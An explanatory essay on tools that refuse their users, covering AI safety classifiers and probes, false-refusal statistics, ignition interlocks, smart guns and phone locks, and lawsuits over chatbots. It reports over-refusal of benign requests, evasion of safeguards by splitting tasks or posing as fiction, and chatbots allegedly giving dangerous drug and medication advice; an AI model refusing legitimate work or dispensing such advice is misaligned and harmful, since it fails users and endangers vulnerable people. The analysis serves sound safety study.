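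People also find dual-use requests hard. When four students rated the harmfulness of a sample of answers on a scale from 0 to 3, each student differed from the average of the other three by 0.56 points on dual-use requests, about twice as much as on clearly benign or clearly malicious ones. This disagreement is a reason for caution about the percentages, especially since AI wrote most of the requests and another AI model did most of the grading. It also means that some of the difficulty comes from the requests. If careful readers can't agree on whether an answer is harmful, engineers have no agreed standard to train a machine to meet.

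### Separate classifiers

Training makes a forbidden answer less likely but doesn't rule it out, so companies add classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden. An earlier system at Anthropic had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Each can miss harm, because an innocent-looking question can draw out a dangerous answer, and a list of quantities may look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's later systems, compared this arrangement with classifiers that examine the request and the answer together.

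Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, describes a process for preventing cyberattacks that takes less. A small program called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testing tools.

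Engineers can use a probe to look inside the model and may detect that it is working on something like a break-in to a computer network, but the probe can't show whether the user is a thief or someone the network's owner hired to test its security. Anthropic's blocks therefore deliberately cover many activities that have both harmful and harmless uses. For Opus 5, the company made an exception for finding weaknesses in source code, because programmers need to do this to secure their own software. Professional defenders can apply to have other blocks removed.

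When classifiers stop a request to Claude Fable 5.2, a more capable Anthropic model, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake therefore still gets help, although it is weaker than what he asked for.

### How often do the tools get it wrong?

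Neither the rate of false refusals nor the rate of missed misuse is enough to judge a model, because a model that refused everything would never miss a misuse. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. The index deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. A high score would show that a model handles clear cases well, but not that it could judge an unclear one like the swinging beam.

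Recent models rarely fail on plainly forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that break its rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, reports 99.78% for Opus 4.5, or about one failure in 450 requests. But Opus 4.5 also refused 0.23% of benign requests on potentially sensitive topics in a companion test, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The false refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

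Error rates are much higher when harmless and harmful material look alike. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on 844 records of biological sequences, some of them for toxins. The models differed greatly in how often they refused outright to deal with a record.

| Model | Toxin records refused | Benign records refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 11.5 |
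| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | – |

Haiku never refused to engage, so it made no false refusals of this kind. Sonnet refused the most toxins but also more than a third of the harmless records. Opus refused slightly fewer toxins than Sonnet and avoided most of Sonnet's false refusals. A company whose model is better at telling the cases apart can therefore reduce one kind of error without an equal increase in the other. The paper warns, however, that a refusal doesn't show that the model had identified a hazard, since the model may have reacted to the general subject.

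Models that get better at refusing harmful requests still often refuse more harmless ones too. In Anthropic's programming tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

None of these rates applies directly to everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its tests use conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are not typical of ordinary traffic. Harmful requests that get through are especially hard to count in practice, because nobody has a list of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore measures how many serious weaknesses human testers find per thousand queries.

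People can also evade safeguards by disguising what they want or by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. OpenAI tests for a related problem, using conversations about violence and self-harm in which the user's intention is apparent only from the whole conversation. A system that examines the whole conversation is more likely to catch such cases, though someone can also spread the parts over several conversations or tools.

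### Why most refusals can be mistaken

Even a tool with low error rates can be wrong most of the times it refuses if harmful requests have a low base rate, meaning that they are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that the tool refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It then refuses 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its 10,094 refusals are correct.

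The tool is fairly accurate by most people's standards, but there are so many harmless requests that a small error rate produces a large number of errors. The result changes as follows when harm is commoner or the tool makes fewer mistakes:

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Correct share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
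| 100 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 49% |

Catching every harmful request makes almost no difference to the share of refusals that are correct. Cutting false refusals by 90% raises that share more than ninefold, and making harmful requests ten times as common has nearly the same effect.

The pattern arises because a refusal multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by a fixed ratio. This ratio is the share of harmful requests that the tool refuses divided by the share of harmless requests that it refuses. In the original example it is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. The odds begin at 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999, so after a refusal they are 95 to 9,999. The ratios in the *BioFirewall* results are of the same kind. If only one record in 10,000 were for a toxin, Sonnet's ratio of 2.2 would mean that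 about one in 4,500 of the records it refused was for a toxin. For Opus the figure would be about one in 870.

This is why it can help to use a probe and then a classifier. Suppose the tool in the example only flags requests, and a second tool with the same error rates checks the 10,094 it flagged. Almost one in a hundred of these requests is now harmful, so the second tool's blocks are correct much more often. It blocks about 90 of the 95 harmful requests and 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, which makes 47% of its blocks correct. This assumes that the two tools make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since both may mistake a nurse's question about lethal doses for a harmful one.

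The 1% figure may also be too high for general traffic. Most people ask for things like recipes or help with a spreadsheet, which no well-designed tool would refuse. False refusals fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles wrongdoing, such as toxicologists and security researchers, so the rate for them can be high even when the average is low.

Anthropic's experience with its Fable models fits the arithmetic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security later reported that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic is right, most of the removed blocks must have been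 false refusals.

A tool can be useful even if most of its refusals are mistaken. In the original example, the tool refuses about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That would be well worth it if each harmful request could lead to an epidemic, but not if the tool were only preventing rude limericks. Anthropic made a choice of this kind with Fable 5.1. Because the model was more skilled at cyberattacks, the company accepted a wider safety margin and said that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. But when most refusals are mistaken, a refusal is very weak evidence against the person who made the request. A company that reported every refused user to the police would report more than a hundred innocent people for each guilty one.

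### Air that will not carry lies

An engineer might try to imitate the air in C. S. Lewis's world with a filter that removes false statements from telephone calls. The filter would need a complete record of what is true, which nobody has. Even with that record, it could not tell which statements were lies. On the usual account, a person lies when she says something she believes is false in order to make someone else believe it. Some philosophers think she can lie without hoping to be believed, but their definitions still depend on what she thinks, not only on whether her statement is true.

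A filter that blocks false statements would block honest mistakes as well as lies. If a woman who has read an old timetable tells a traveller that the last bus leaves at ten, when it actually leaves at nine, she hasn't lied, but the filter would silence her. This might help the traveller, but anyone who thought the filter detected lies would think she was lying.

The filter can also fail to stop an attempt to deceive. An innkeeper wants a traveller to take a room, so he says there are no more buses tonight, although he believes one is still due. Unknown to him, that bus has broken down. His statement is true by accident, so the filter would let it through.

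Fiction causes a different problem. An actor playing a villain might tell another character that her husband has drowned. The sentence is false, but the actor isn't deceiving anyone, because the audience knows there is no husband. A filter that blocked false sentences would therefore block most plays. The engineer could exempt speech labelled as fiction, but the listener would have to hear the label too. Otherwise a swindler could label his lies as fiction to get them past the filter, and his victim might still believe them.

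Somebody can also deceive without saying anything false. A buyer asks a man whether the car he is selling has ever been in an accident, and the man replies that he has driven it for five years without a scratch. This is true, but the previous owner drove it into a wall, and the seller hopes the buyer won't ask about him. Many people would say the seller has misled the buyer without lying. If so, even Lewis's air would carry his answer. To stop him, the air would have to respond to what he expected the buyer to conclude, because the same words would be honest from a man who had never heard about the wall.

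An AI model could do better than a list of true sentences, because it can use context to estimate what a speaker believes and wants. Its refusals would then be judged refusals, with the same two kinds of error as before. Engineers can block a few common deceptions more reliably by checking a fixed condition instead. For example, a mail system can check whether a message that appears to come from a bank was sent from the bank's servers. This stops many impostors without anyone having to guess their intentions, but a message from the bank itself that misleads customers about its charges will pass the check.

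## What have cars, weapons and printers that refuse achieved?

Checking a fixed condition works for cars as well as for mail. The best-studied physical tool that refuses its user is the alcohol ignition interlock, a breath tester wired to a car's starter. The driver blows into it, and the engine will not start if the alcohol reading is too high. Courts usually impose one on people convicted of drink driving.

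In 2022 BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales in Australia, evaluated the state's interlock programme. A car in the programme won't start if the driver's blood alcohol concentration is 0.02 or more, below the ordinary legal limit of 0.05. While the car is running, the driver must give further breath samples at random intervals, with several minutes to pull over each time. A camera records who gives each sample. Every two or three months a technician downloads the results, including any attempt to start the car after drinking.

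Engineers first tried to measure impairment itself. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* describes one prototype, the Quick Key, which tested a driver's reaction time. But people's reactions vary so much that these devices produced many false refusals, so later designs measured alcohol instead. An alcohol test misses drivers who are exhausted or have taken drugs, but it is much less likely to strand a sober driver.

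### Does the interlock work while it is in the car?

Simple comparisons can mislead because drivers who accept an interlock differ from those who don't. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, which reviews 15 studies, found that interlock drivers tended to be older, have higher incomes, drive more, and have more offences or more serious ones. Some of these differences would make interlocks look more effective than they are, and others less effective.

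Two trials in Maryland avoided this problem by assigning drivers at random. All the drivers had several alcohol-related offences and were about to get their licences back. Some had to use an interlock for one year in the earlier trial or two years in the later one, while the others got ordinary supervision. Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction* summarises both trials. The table also includes the Community Guide's review and the New South Wales evaluation.

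| Study | Method | Reoffending with the device | Reoffending after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, one year (Blueprints) | 1,387 drivers, randomised | 64% lower | No significant difference |
| Maryland, two years (Blueprints) | 1,927 drivers, randomised | 36% lower | 32% lower over two years |
| The Community Guide | 15 studies, mostly not randomised | 67% lower (median) | About the same as other offenders |
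| New South Wales (BOCSAR) | Drivers just above and below a legal threshold | 86% lower | Somewhat lower, but uncertain |

In the one-year trial, 17 of the 698 drivers assigned to interlocks reoffended, compared with 46 of the 689 others, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*. Only about 57% of the interlock group fitted the device at the start. Another 23% signed a statement that they owned no car and would not drive one without an interlock. The researchers kept all drivers in their assigned groups for the analysis, whether or not they fitted the device, so the 64% reduction in reoffending measures the effect of the order. The reduction may be larger among drivers who actually have an interlock.

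Cochrane's 2004 review, *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, reports the same 64% reduction, but the figure comes from the same trial, so the review does not confirm it independently. The other ten studies in the review were not randomised, and Cochrane considered most of the research less than high quality.

The New South Wales evaluation relied on the legal threshold for the interlock programme, which covered first-time offenders only if their reading was 0.15 or more. Someone with a reading of 0.151 is probably much like someone with a reading of 0.149, so a sudden change in reoffending at the threshold is likely to come from the difference in penalties. BOCSAR estimated that taking up the device reduced the chance of another drink-driving offence during the interlock period by 11 percentage points, which is the 86% reduction in the table.

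That figure probably overstates the device's effect. When BOCSAR ran the same comparison on drivers who offended before the programme existed, those above the line reoffended less than those below it, by about 3 percentage points over the equivalent period. After the programme began, the gap was about 6 points, counting everyone above the line whether or not they had an interlock. Drivers above the line already faced heavier penalties before the programme, which may explain the earlier gap. The interlock seems to have added a good deal to the effect of those penalties, but the penalties may account for some of the 86%.

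### What happens after removal?

Most of the older research found that the benefit ended when the device was removed. The one-year Maryland trial is a clear example. Over the full two years, 5.9% of the interlock group and 9.1% of the others reoffended. These percentages imply that about 24 interlock drivers and 17 others first reoffended in the second year. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the interlock group because more of the highest-risk drivers in the other group had already reoffended. But there is no sign that the benefit lasted after the interlocks were removed.

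The two-year trial did find a lasting effect. It remains unclear whether drivers need two years to form a new habit, because nobody assigned drivers at random to one year or two. The trials took place at different times with different drivers, and the later one followed more people for longer after removal, so it had a better chance of detecting an effect.

Evidence from New South Wales is inconclusive on whether interlocks reduce reoffending after they are removed. BOCSAR estimated that reoffending was 3.1 percentage points lower in the two years after the interlock period. When it left out the drivers closest to the 0.15 line, as a check on the method, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Some drivers also still had the device during what the study counted as the period after removal, because they had started late or had their orders extended.

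Treatment may do more than a longer order. Florida began requiring alcohol treatment for interlock drivers with three violations, each recorded when the car refused to start twice within four hours. *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (2016) compared 640 repeat offenders who received treatment with 806 similar offenders who were not required to have it. After the interlocks were removed, the treated drivers reoffended 32% less (margin of error 9% to 49%). The study matched drivers instead of randomising them, so the groups may have differed in some unrecorded way. Still, it suggests that the state can also use a car's refusals to identify people who are still trying to drive after drinking, and then treat the drinking.

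Many American states also use an ignition interlock's records to decide when it can be removed. In 33 states and the District of Columbia, a driver must first complete a set number of days without a violation, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving*.

### The cars without interlocks

An interlock can only stop the car it is wired to, and many offenders never have one. In the studies that the Community Guide reviewed, between less than 1% and 64% of offenders took part, with a median of 13%. An early trial in Queensland referred 225 offenders for interlocks, but only 15 had installed one after two years, mostly because of the cost. The New South Wales programme is mandatory in name, but an offender can refuse the device and accept a five-year driving ban instead. About 56% of eligible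 offenders started the programme, including only 43% of the most serious repeat offenders.

Participants rarely tried to trick the interlock. By April 2020 the New South Wales authorities had recorded 243 breaches. In 9 the driver used someone else's breath, in 29 the device was not working or the driver had bypassed it, and in 199 the driver drove without an interlock installed. The Community Guide describes a similar loophole in American laws, where offenders can say they have no car and then drive one registered to someone else.

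The programme still reduced drink driving among eligible offenders as a whole, including those who refused the device. BOCSAR estimated that it cut the share who reoffended within three years of their court case by 3.4 percentage points, from 8.2% before the programme, and the share who reoffended within five years by 6.0 points, from 14.3%. BOCSAR put both reductions at about 43%, which is a better guide than the 86% figure to what a government could expect from a similar scheme.

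BOCSAR found no significant effect on crashes, despite the fall in offences. This is weak evidence against interlocks, because only about one offender in 200 had an alcohol-related crash within three years. BOCSAR calculated that it would have needed about 39,000 drivers to detect a plausible reduction, several times as many as it had near the 0.15 threshold. Interlocks also let offenders drive again. The Community Guide reports that drivers with interlocks had more crashes in total than drivers with suspended licences, probably because they drove more, but their crash rate was similar to the general public's.

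To estimate the effect of interlocks on deaths, researchers have had to compare whole American states. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) compared impaired drivers in fatal crashes between 2001 and 2019 across states with different laws. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drink driving had 26% fewer such drivers than states with no interlock law, and states that required them only for repeat offenders had 9% fewer. Another comparison linked mandatory laws to a 15% fall in alcohol-related deaths, and a third, covering a longer period, linked them to a 7% fall in fatal crashes involving a drunk driver. The studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. A state that passes a strict interlock law may also have started policing drink driving harder, and the effects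 of the two are difficult to separate.

### Alcohol sensors in every new car

In November 2021 the US Congress passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which called for technology to prevent drunk driving in all new passenger cars. It gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration three years to write a rule. By the deadline in November 2024, the agency had published only an early notice asking for comments.

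The act requires passive technology, which works without the driver blowing into anything. Government and carmakers had been developing such sensors since 2008 through a research programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, or DADSS. One sensor draws in air near the driver and uses infrared light to measure its alcohol and its carbon dioxide, which shows how much the cabin air has diluted the driver's breath. A second sensor shines infrared light into a fingertip. The law professor Michael Rich used DADSS as his main example of an impossibility structure, his term for a government mandate that uses technology to make a crime impossible, according to Elon University's *Michael Rich authors "Should We Make Crime Impossible?"*.

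Congress also allowed carmakers to monitor how a person drives instead of measuring alcohol. Such monitoring could catch drivers a breath sensor would miss but, as with the Quick Key, it is hard to tell a drunk driver from a sober one who is tired, old or unfamiliar with the car.

A device for the whole population also needs to be far more accurate than one for convicted offenders. Suppose 200 million people each start a car four times a day, and a sensor wrongly refuses one sober start in 10,000. Each driver would meet a false refusal only about once in seven years, but there would be 80,000 of them across the country every day, some affecting people on the way to a hospital.

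Supporters expect large benefits. The Colorado Department of Transportation cites a 2021 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which estimated that alcohol detection in all vehicles could prevent nearly 12,000 deaths a year. This forecast is generous, since a press release on Newswise puts all deaths in crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers at about 10,000 a year. The total varies from year to year, but preventing 12,000 deaths would require working sensors in nearly every car. American cars often stay on the road for well over a decade, so even a rule that worked perfectly would take a long time to achieve that.

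The European Union has gone less far on alcohol. According to *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, its revised General Safety Regulation of 2019 should make all new vehicles ready for an alcohol interlock, but it doesn't require anyone to install one.

### A speed limit the driver can overrule

The same regulation has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car sold in the EU since July 2024. The car works out the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. The manufacturer can choose whether the car responds to speeding with a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a reduction in engine power. Drivers can overrule even the strongest of these by pressing harder on the pedal. They can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

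Speed assistance hardly counts as a refusing tool, because the driver can override it. It makes speeding slightly more annoying. The override has a practical purpose, since cameras misread signs, maps go out of date, and a car that suddenly held to 30 on a motorway would be dangerous. With an override, a mistaken limit only irritates the driver for a moment.

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigned for the rule, promoted estimates that the technology could cut collisions by 30% and deaths by 20%. These forecasts were made before the mandate. They depend heavily on drivers leaving the system on, so a fair test would have to record how often they do. Any effect will be hard to see in national death counts for years, because most cars on European roads are older than the rule.

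### Guns, drones and printers

Several companies have made guns that are supposed to fire only for an authorised user. Armatix, a German company, sold a pistol that worked when it was close to a special wristwatch. In 2017 a hacker showed that holding a few cheap magnets against the gun defeated the lock. The American company Biofire sells a pistol that unlocks when it recognises its owner's fingerprint or face, and locks again when the owner lets go.

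Smart guns check who is holding them but can't tell what he intends to do. They could stop a toddler who finds a pistol in a drawer, or a burglar who steals one. They would not stop an owner from committing murder or killing himself, and suicides make up more than half of American gun deaths. An owner could also die if his gun wrongly refused to fire while someone was attacking him, which is one reason many gun owners distrust the idea. New Jersey passed a law in 2002 that would eventually have allowed dealers to sell only smart handguns, but it provoked so much opposition that in 2019 the state replaced it with a requirement that dealers stock an approved model. Very few people own these guns, so claims about the lives they could save are still predictions.

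Drones were once a more promising case. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, used satellite positioning to keep its drones out of areas around sites such as major airports and prisons. Users with a good reason could apply to DJI to unlock an area. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that users can dismiss. It pointed out that American regulators had never required the blocks, and argued that the operator should be responsible for where a drone flies. DJI also said that a similar change in Europe a year earlier had produced no evidence of greater risk. That claim would be hard to check. Aircraft pilots report many drones near airports, but from a cockpit they can seldom tell who made a drone or whether its software should have kept it away.

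The newest proposals concern 3D printers, which build objects from digital designs and can produce working gun parts. In early 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and Washington State proposed requiring printers sold there to detect designs for gun parts and refuse to print them. Software would compare each print job with known designs or look for suspicious shapes.

Gun parts are harder for a 3D printer to recognise than banknotes are for a photocopier. Many colour photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, which they detect by a pattern of small circles that central banks print on the notes. Gun designs have no such mark. A user can change a part's shape slightly, or print it in two pieces and glue them together, and a harmless bracket or toy may look much like part of a pistol. The printer would have to estimate what an object is for, so its decision would be closer to an AI model's judgement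 about whether to refuse a request than to a photocopier's check for circles. Owners who know how can also replace the software on many printers, and anyone can use a printer bought before the rule took effect.

### Did thieves go elsewhere?

A common objection to all these tools is that they displace crime, so that people who can't commit it in one way, place or time commit it in another, as when a burglar who finds one house locked tries the next. Researchers in situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce opportunities for crime instead of punishing or reforming offenders, have tested this objection for decades. *Transforming Piecemeal Social Engineering into "Grand" Crime Prevention Policy* (Freilich and Newman, 2015) cites a systematic review which found that most situational measures reduced crime overall, even after allowing for displacement.

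The strongest example is the electronic immobiliser, another refusing tool in cars, which disables the ignition and fuel supply unless it detects the right key. Farrell and Tilley (2020), in *Elegant security*, report that thefts of vehicles in England and Wales fell by 87% between 1993 and 2016. Many other crimes also fell in those years, so immobilisers can't explain the whole drop. But Farrell and Tilley cite studies from Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain that found security devices, especially immobilisers, were central to the decline in vehicle crime.

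Displacement still happens when a weaker target is easy to find. From 2021, American thieves learned from online videos that many Hyundai and Kia cars had no immobiliser, and thefts of those models rose sharply. Thieves also steal cars with keyless entry by relaying the radio signal from a key inside the owner's house. The immobiliser still works, but it lets the car start because it detects the right key.

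Phones have a more mixed record. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) describes the first remedy, blacklisting. Every handset transmits a serial number when it connects to a network. When an owner reports a theft, the network adds that number to a list of phones it will not connect, and networks can share their lists. Sharing could in principle make a stolen phone worthless everywhere, but a 2012 count found only eight countries where every network shared its list daily. Thieves sold phones abroad or reprogrammed them with the serial number of a legitimate handset. By one estimate, between 5% and 8% of the phones in use in Britain had been reprogrammed.

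In 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which makes a wiped iPhone unusable until someone enters the previous owner's account password. A thief can still take the phone, but it is worth less when resold. Officials in New York, San Francisco and London announced in 2015 that thefts had fallen by between a quarter and a half in the year after the lock appeared. Farrell and Tilley also credit remote locking for a fall in phone thefts. But the officials' figures were before-and-after counts with no comparison group, and the officials had campaigned for such locks. In New York, thefts of iPhones fell while thefts of Samsung phones, which did not yet have a comparable lock as standard, rose. Some thieves appear to have switched to Samsung phones, though those phones were also becoming more popular.

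The fall did not last everywhere. London's police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024. Some thieves now watch a victim type her passcode before they take the phone, or grab it from her hand while it is unlocked. Others send her messages that pretend to be from Apple and ask for her password. If these methods fail, they can sell the phone to dealers abroad, who break it up for its screen and other parts. Apple has responded with a setting that, when the phone is away from the owner's usual places, makes a thief wait an hour and pass a face or fingerprint check twice before he can change the account password. Farrell warned in 2015 that thieves might get round remote locks as they had got round blacklists, and he was broadly right.

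### Why some refusals work better than others

The interlock and the immobiliser both respond to something very close to the prohibited act, since a car usually shouldn't be started by a drunk driver or without its key. The authorised-user gun does less well, because the person who would misuse it often has a fingerprint it accepts. The proposed printer filter does worse still, because no measurable feature of a piece of plastic separates gun parts from everything else.

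Convenience matters too. Farrell and Tilley argue that good security should be on by default and take almost no effort, and note that people stop using awkward devices, such as steering-wheel braces, even when they work. An immobiliser locks the car without the owner thinking about it. The interlock is much less convenient and costs a driver in New South Wales more than 2,000 Australian dollars a year, so courts and inspectors have to keep it in the car. No court or inspector kept DJI's blocks in place, and the company removed them in a software update when it no longer wanted them.

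A refusal also achieves more when the user has no alternative. Immobilisers worked well once nearly all new cars had them, because a thief who gave up on one car found an immobiliser in the next. An interlock blocks only the car it is fitted to, so the driver can still use another, as most of the breaches in New South Wales show. If a state regulated new printers, people could still use old printers, printers from other states and ordinary metalworking tools.

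Even the best of these tools stops casual offenders more reliably than determined ones. Farrell and Tilley write that joyriding has practically died out, while professional car theft has fallen by about three-quarters. A car that wouldn't start could put off a teenager who wanted a ride, but a professional had a reason to learn how the lock worked. If printer filters follow the same pattern, they will mostly stop people who download a well-known design and print it, and will do much less to stop people who make guns for a living.

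## Who is responsible when a tool refuses, or fails to?

A drunk driver whose interlock keeps the car from starting hasn't hurt anybody, and neither has a man whose beam goes soft as he swings it at someone. Both may still have committed a crime, because the law punishes some failed attempts. If a faulty interlock lets a drunk driver start the car, he is to blame for driving it, but anyone he injures may also blame the company that built the device.

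### Attempts that could not have succeeded

English courts used to acquit people who had tried to do something impossible. In Haughton v Smith (1973), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that a man could not be guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods, because the goods no longer counted as stolen once the police had recovered them. Parliament changed the rule in the Criminal Attempts Act 1981. In R v Shivpuri (1986), the Lords upheld the conviction of a man who believed he was handling smuggled drugs but had only harmless vegetable matter. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on since 1962, a person can be guilty of an attempt if their conduct would have been a crime had the facts been as they believed.

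A man who doesn't know that his beam will soften is guilty of an attempt, because he would be wounding his neighbour if the wood were as hard as he believes. The Model Penal Code lets a court dismiss a charge when the method was so unlikely to work that neither the act nor the person is dangerous. Sticking pins in a doll to kill an enemy is a common example. But the man with the beam chose a method that normally works, so he is still dangerous.

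If Howsepian's principle is right, a man who knows that the beam will soften can't intend to injure anyone with it, so he isn't attempting to. He could still be guilty of something less serious. In English law it is an assault to make someone expect immediate violence, so he commits one if he deliberately frightens a neighbour who hasn't heard about the beams. Hitting the neighbour with the softened beam is a battery. If he swings hoping that this beam is the rare one that stays hard, the low chance of injury is not a defence.

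People usually know when a tool they are using might refuse. A driver might blow into an interlock the morning after a party to find out whether he is sober enough to drive. He means to drive only if the device lets him, so he isn't trying to drive drunk. Relying on the device is sensible if the sensor is accurate, but if it wrongly passes him, he will still be driving drunk.

Requests to an AI model often fall outside the law of attempts. In England, an attempt requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, and asking how to make a poison is usually preparation. Some laws, such as those on terrorism, make preparation itself a crime. Where no such law applies, the model may refuse before the police could charge anyone.

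### Is the thwarted attacker less to blame?

Suppose two men swing beams at their neighbours with equal force and hatred, but only one beam softens. Philosophers call this moral luck, a problem that Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams put in its modern form in 1976. It seems unfair to blame people for what they can't control, and neither man controlled how his beam behaved, so they seem to deserve equal blame. Yet most people would be angrier with the man who cracked a skull, and many legal systems would punish him more. In California, an attempt usually carries half the prison term of the completed crime.

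The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggested a way to make sense of both reactions. The man whose beam stayed hard is no more blameworthy than the other man, but he is responsible for more things, an injury as well as a choice. He owes his neighbour compensation, for example, and the other man does not. This seems right for the two men. It also fits Boër's reply to the free will defence, since the God he describes prevents injuries without changing anyone's guilt.

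David Lewis suggested in 1989 that lighter sentences for failed attempts could work as a kind of lottery. Everyone who tries to kill takes the same risk of a heavier sentence, and whether the victim dies determines who receives it. Equally guilty people would then get equal treatment, provided that the state may leave part of a punishment to chance, which he was not sure about. In a world where every beam softens, nobody could receive the heavier sentence, so courts would have to base the whole punishment on the attempt.

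A failed attempt sometimes gives a court a reason for leniency, since an attacker who misses at close range may have been half-hearted. A softened beam gives no such reason, because it would have softened however hard the attacker swung it. Likewise, if a user was planning a poisoning and an AI model refused to help, the refusal is no reason to treat him leniently.

### When a missing refusal is a defect

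People don't usually sue a timber merchant when an attacker uses one of his beams as a weapon. But a merchant who advertised softening beams and sold one that stayed hard might well be sued, especially if the victim had trusted the advertisement and so hadn't tried to get away.

California courts can find a product's design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. A chatbot's past refusals can help a plaintiff argue either point. People who have seen it decline dangerous requests expect it to keep doing so, and each refusal is evidence that the company knew how to make it refuse.

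The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT at first declined to advise him on drugs, but began giving him information about doses and combinations after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court*. OpenAI replied that he had used a version that is no longer available.

Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made advice on prescriptions as strictly off-limits as reproducing copyrighted text. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rulebook treats the copyright rule as a limit that users can't override, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less force. The comparison shows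 that OpenAI can set firm limits, but a program can check an answer against a known text far more easily than it can recognise dangerous medical advice. A complete ban would also stop ChatGPT from telling people what to do about a missed dose.

The first important ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

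In Raine v. OpenAI, which is ongoing, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that he got past its safeguards by saying he was writing a story. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also argued that any harm was due at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. This argument is weaker for a refusing tool than for an ordinary one, because its safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, just as an ignition interlock is meant to prevent drunk driving.

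In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with similar cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). There were 12 of them, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In four, the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That may be hard to prove, because they would have to show that somebody at the company acted deliberately, and a chatbot's words are poor evidence of its makers' intent. The grouping determines where the early stages of the cases take place, but not whether ChatGPT was defective. None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict by late 2026.

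*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that on 21 October OpenAI was asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company challenged the basis for product liability by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, and also argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. The widow of one victim had alleged that ChatGPT either failed to piece together the threat from the accused man's conversations or was never properly designed to recognise it. The judge in Garcia rejected a similar argument about products, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

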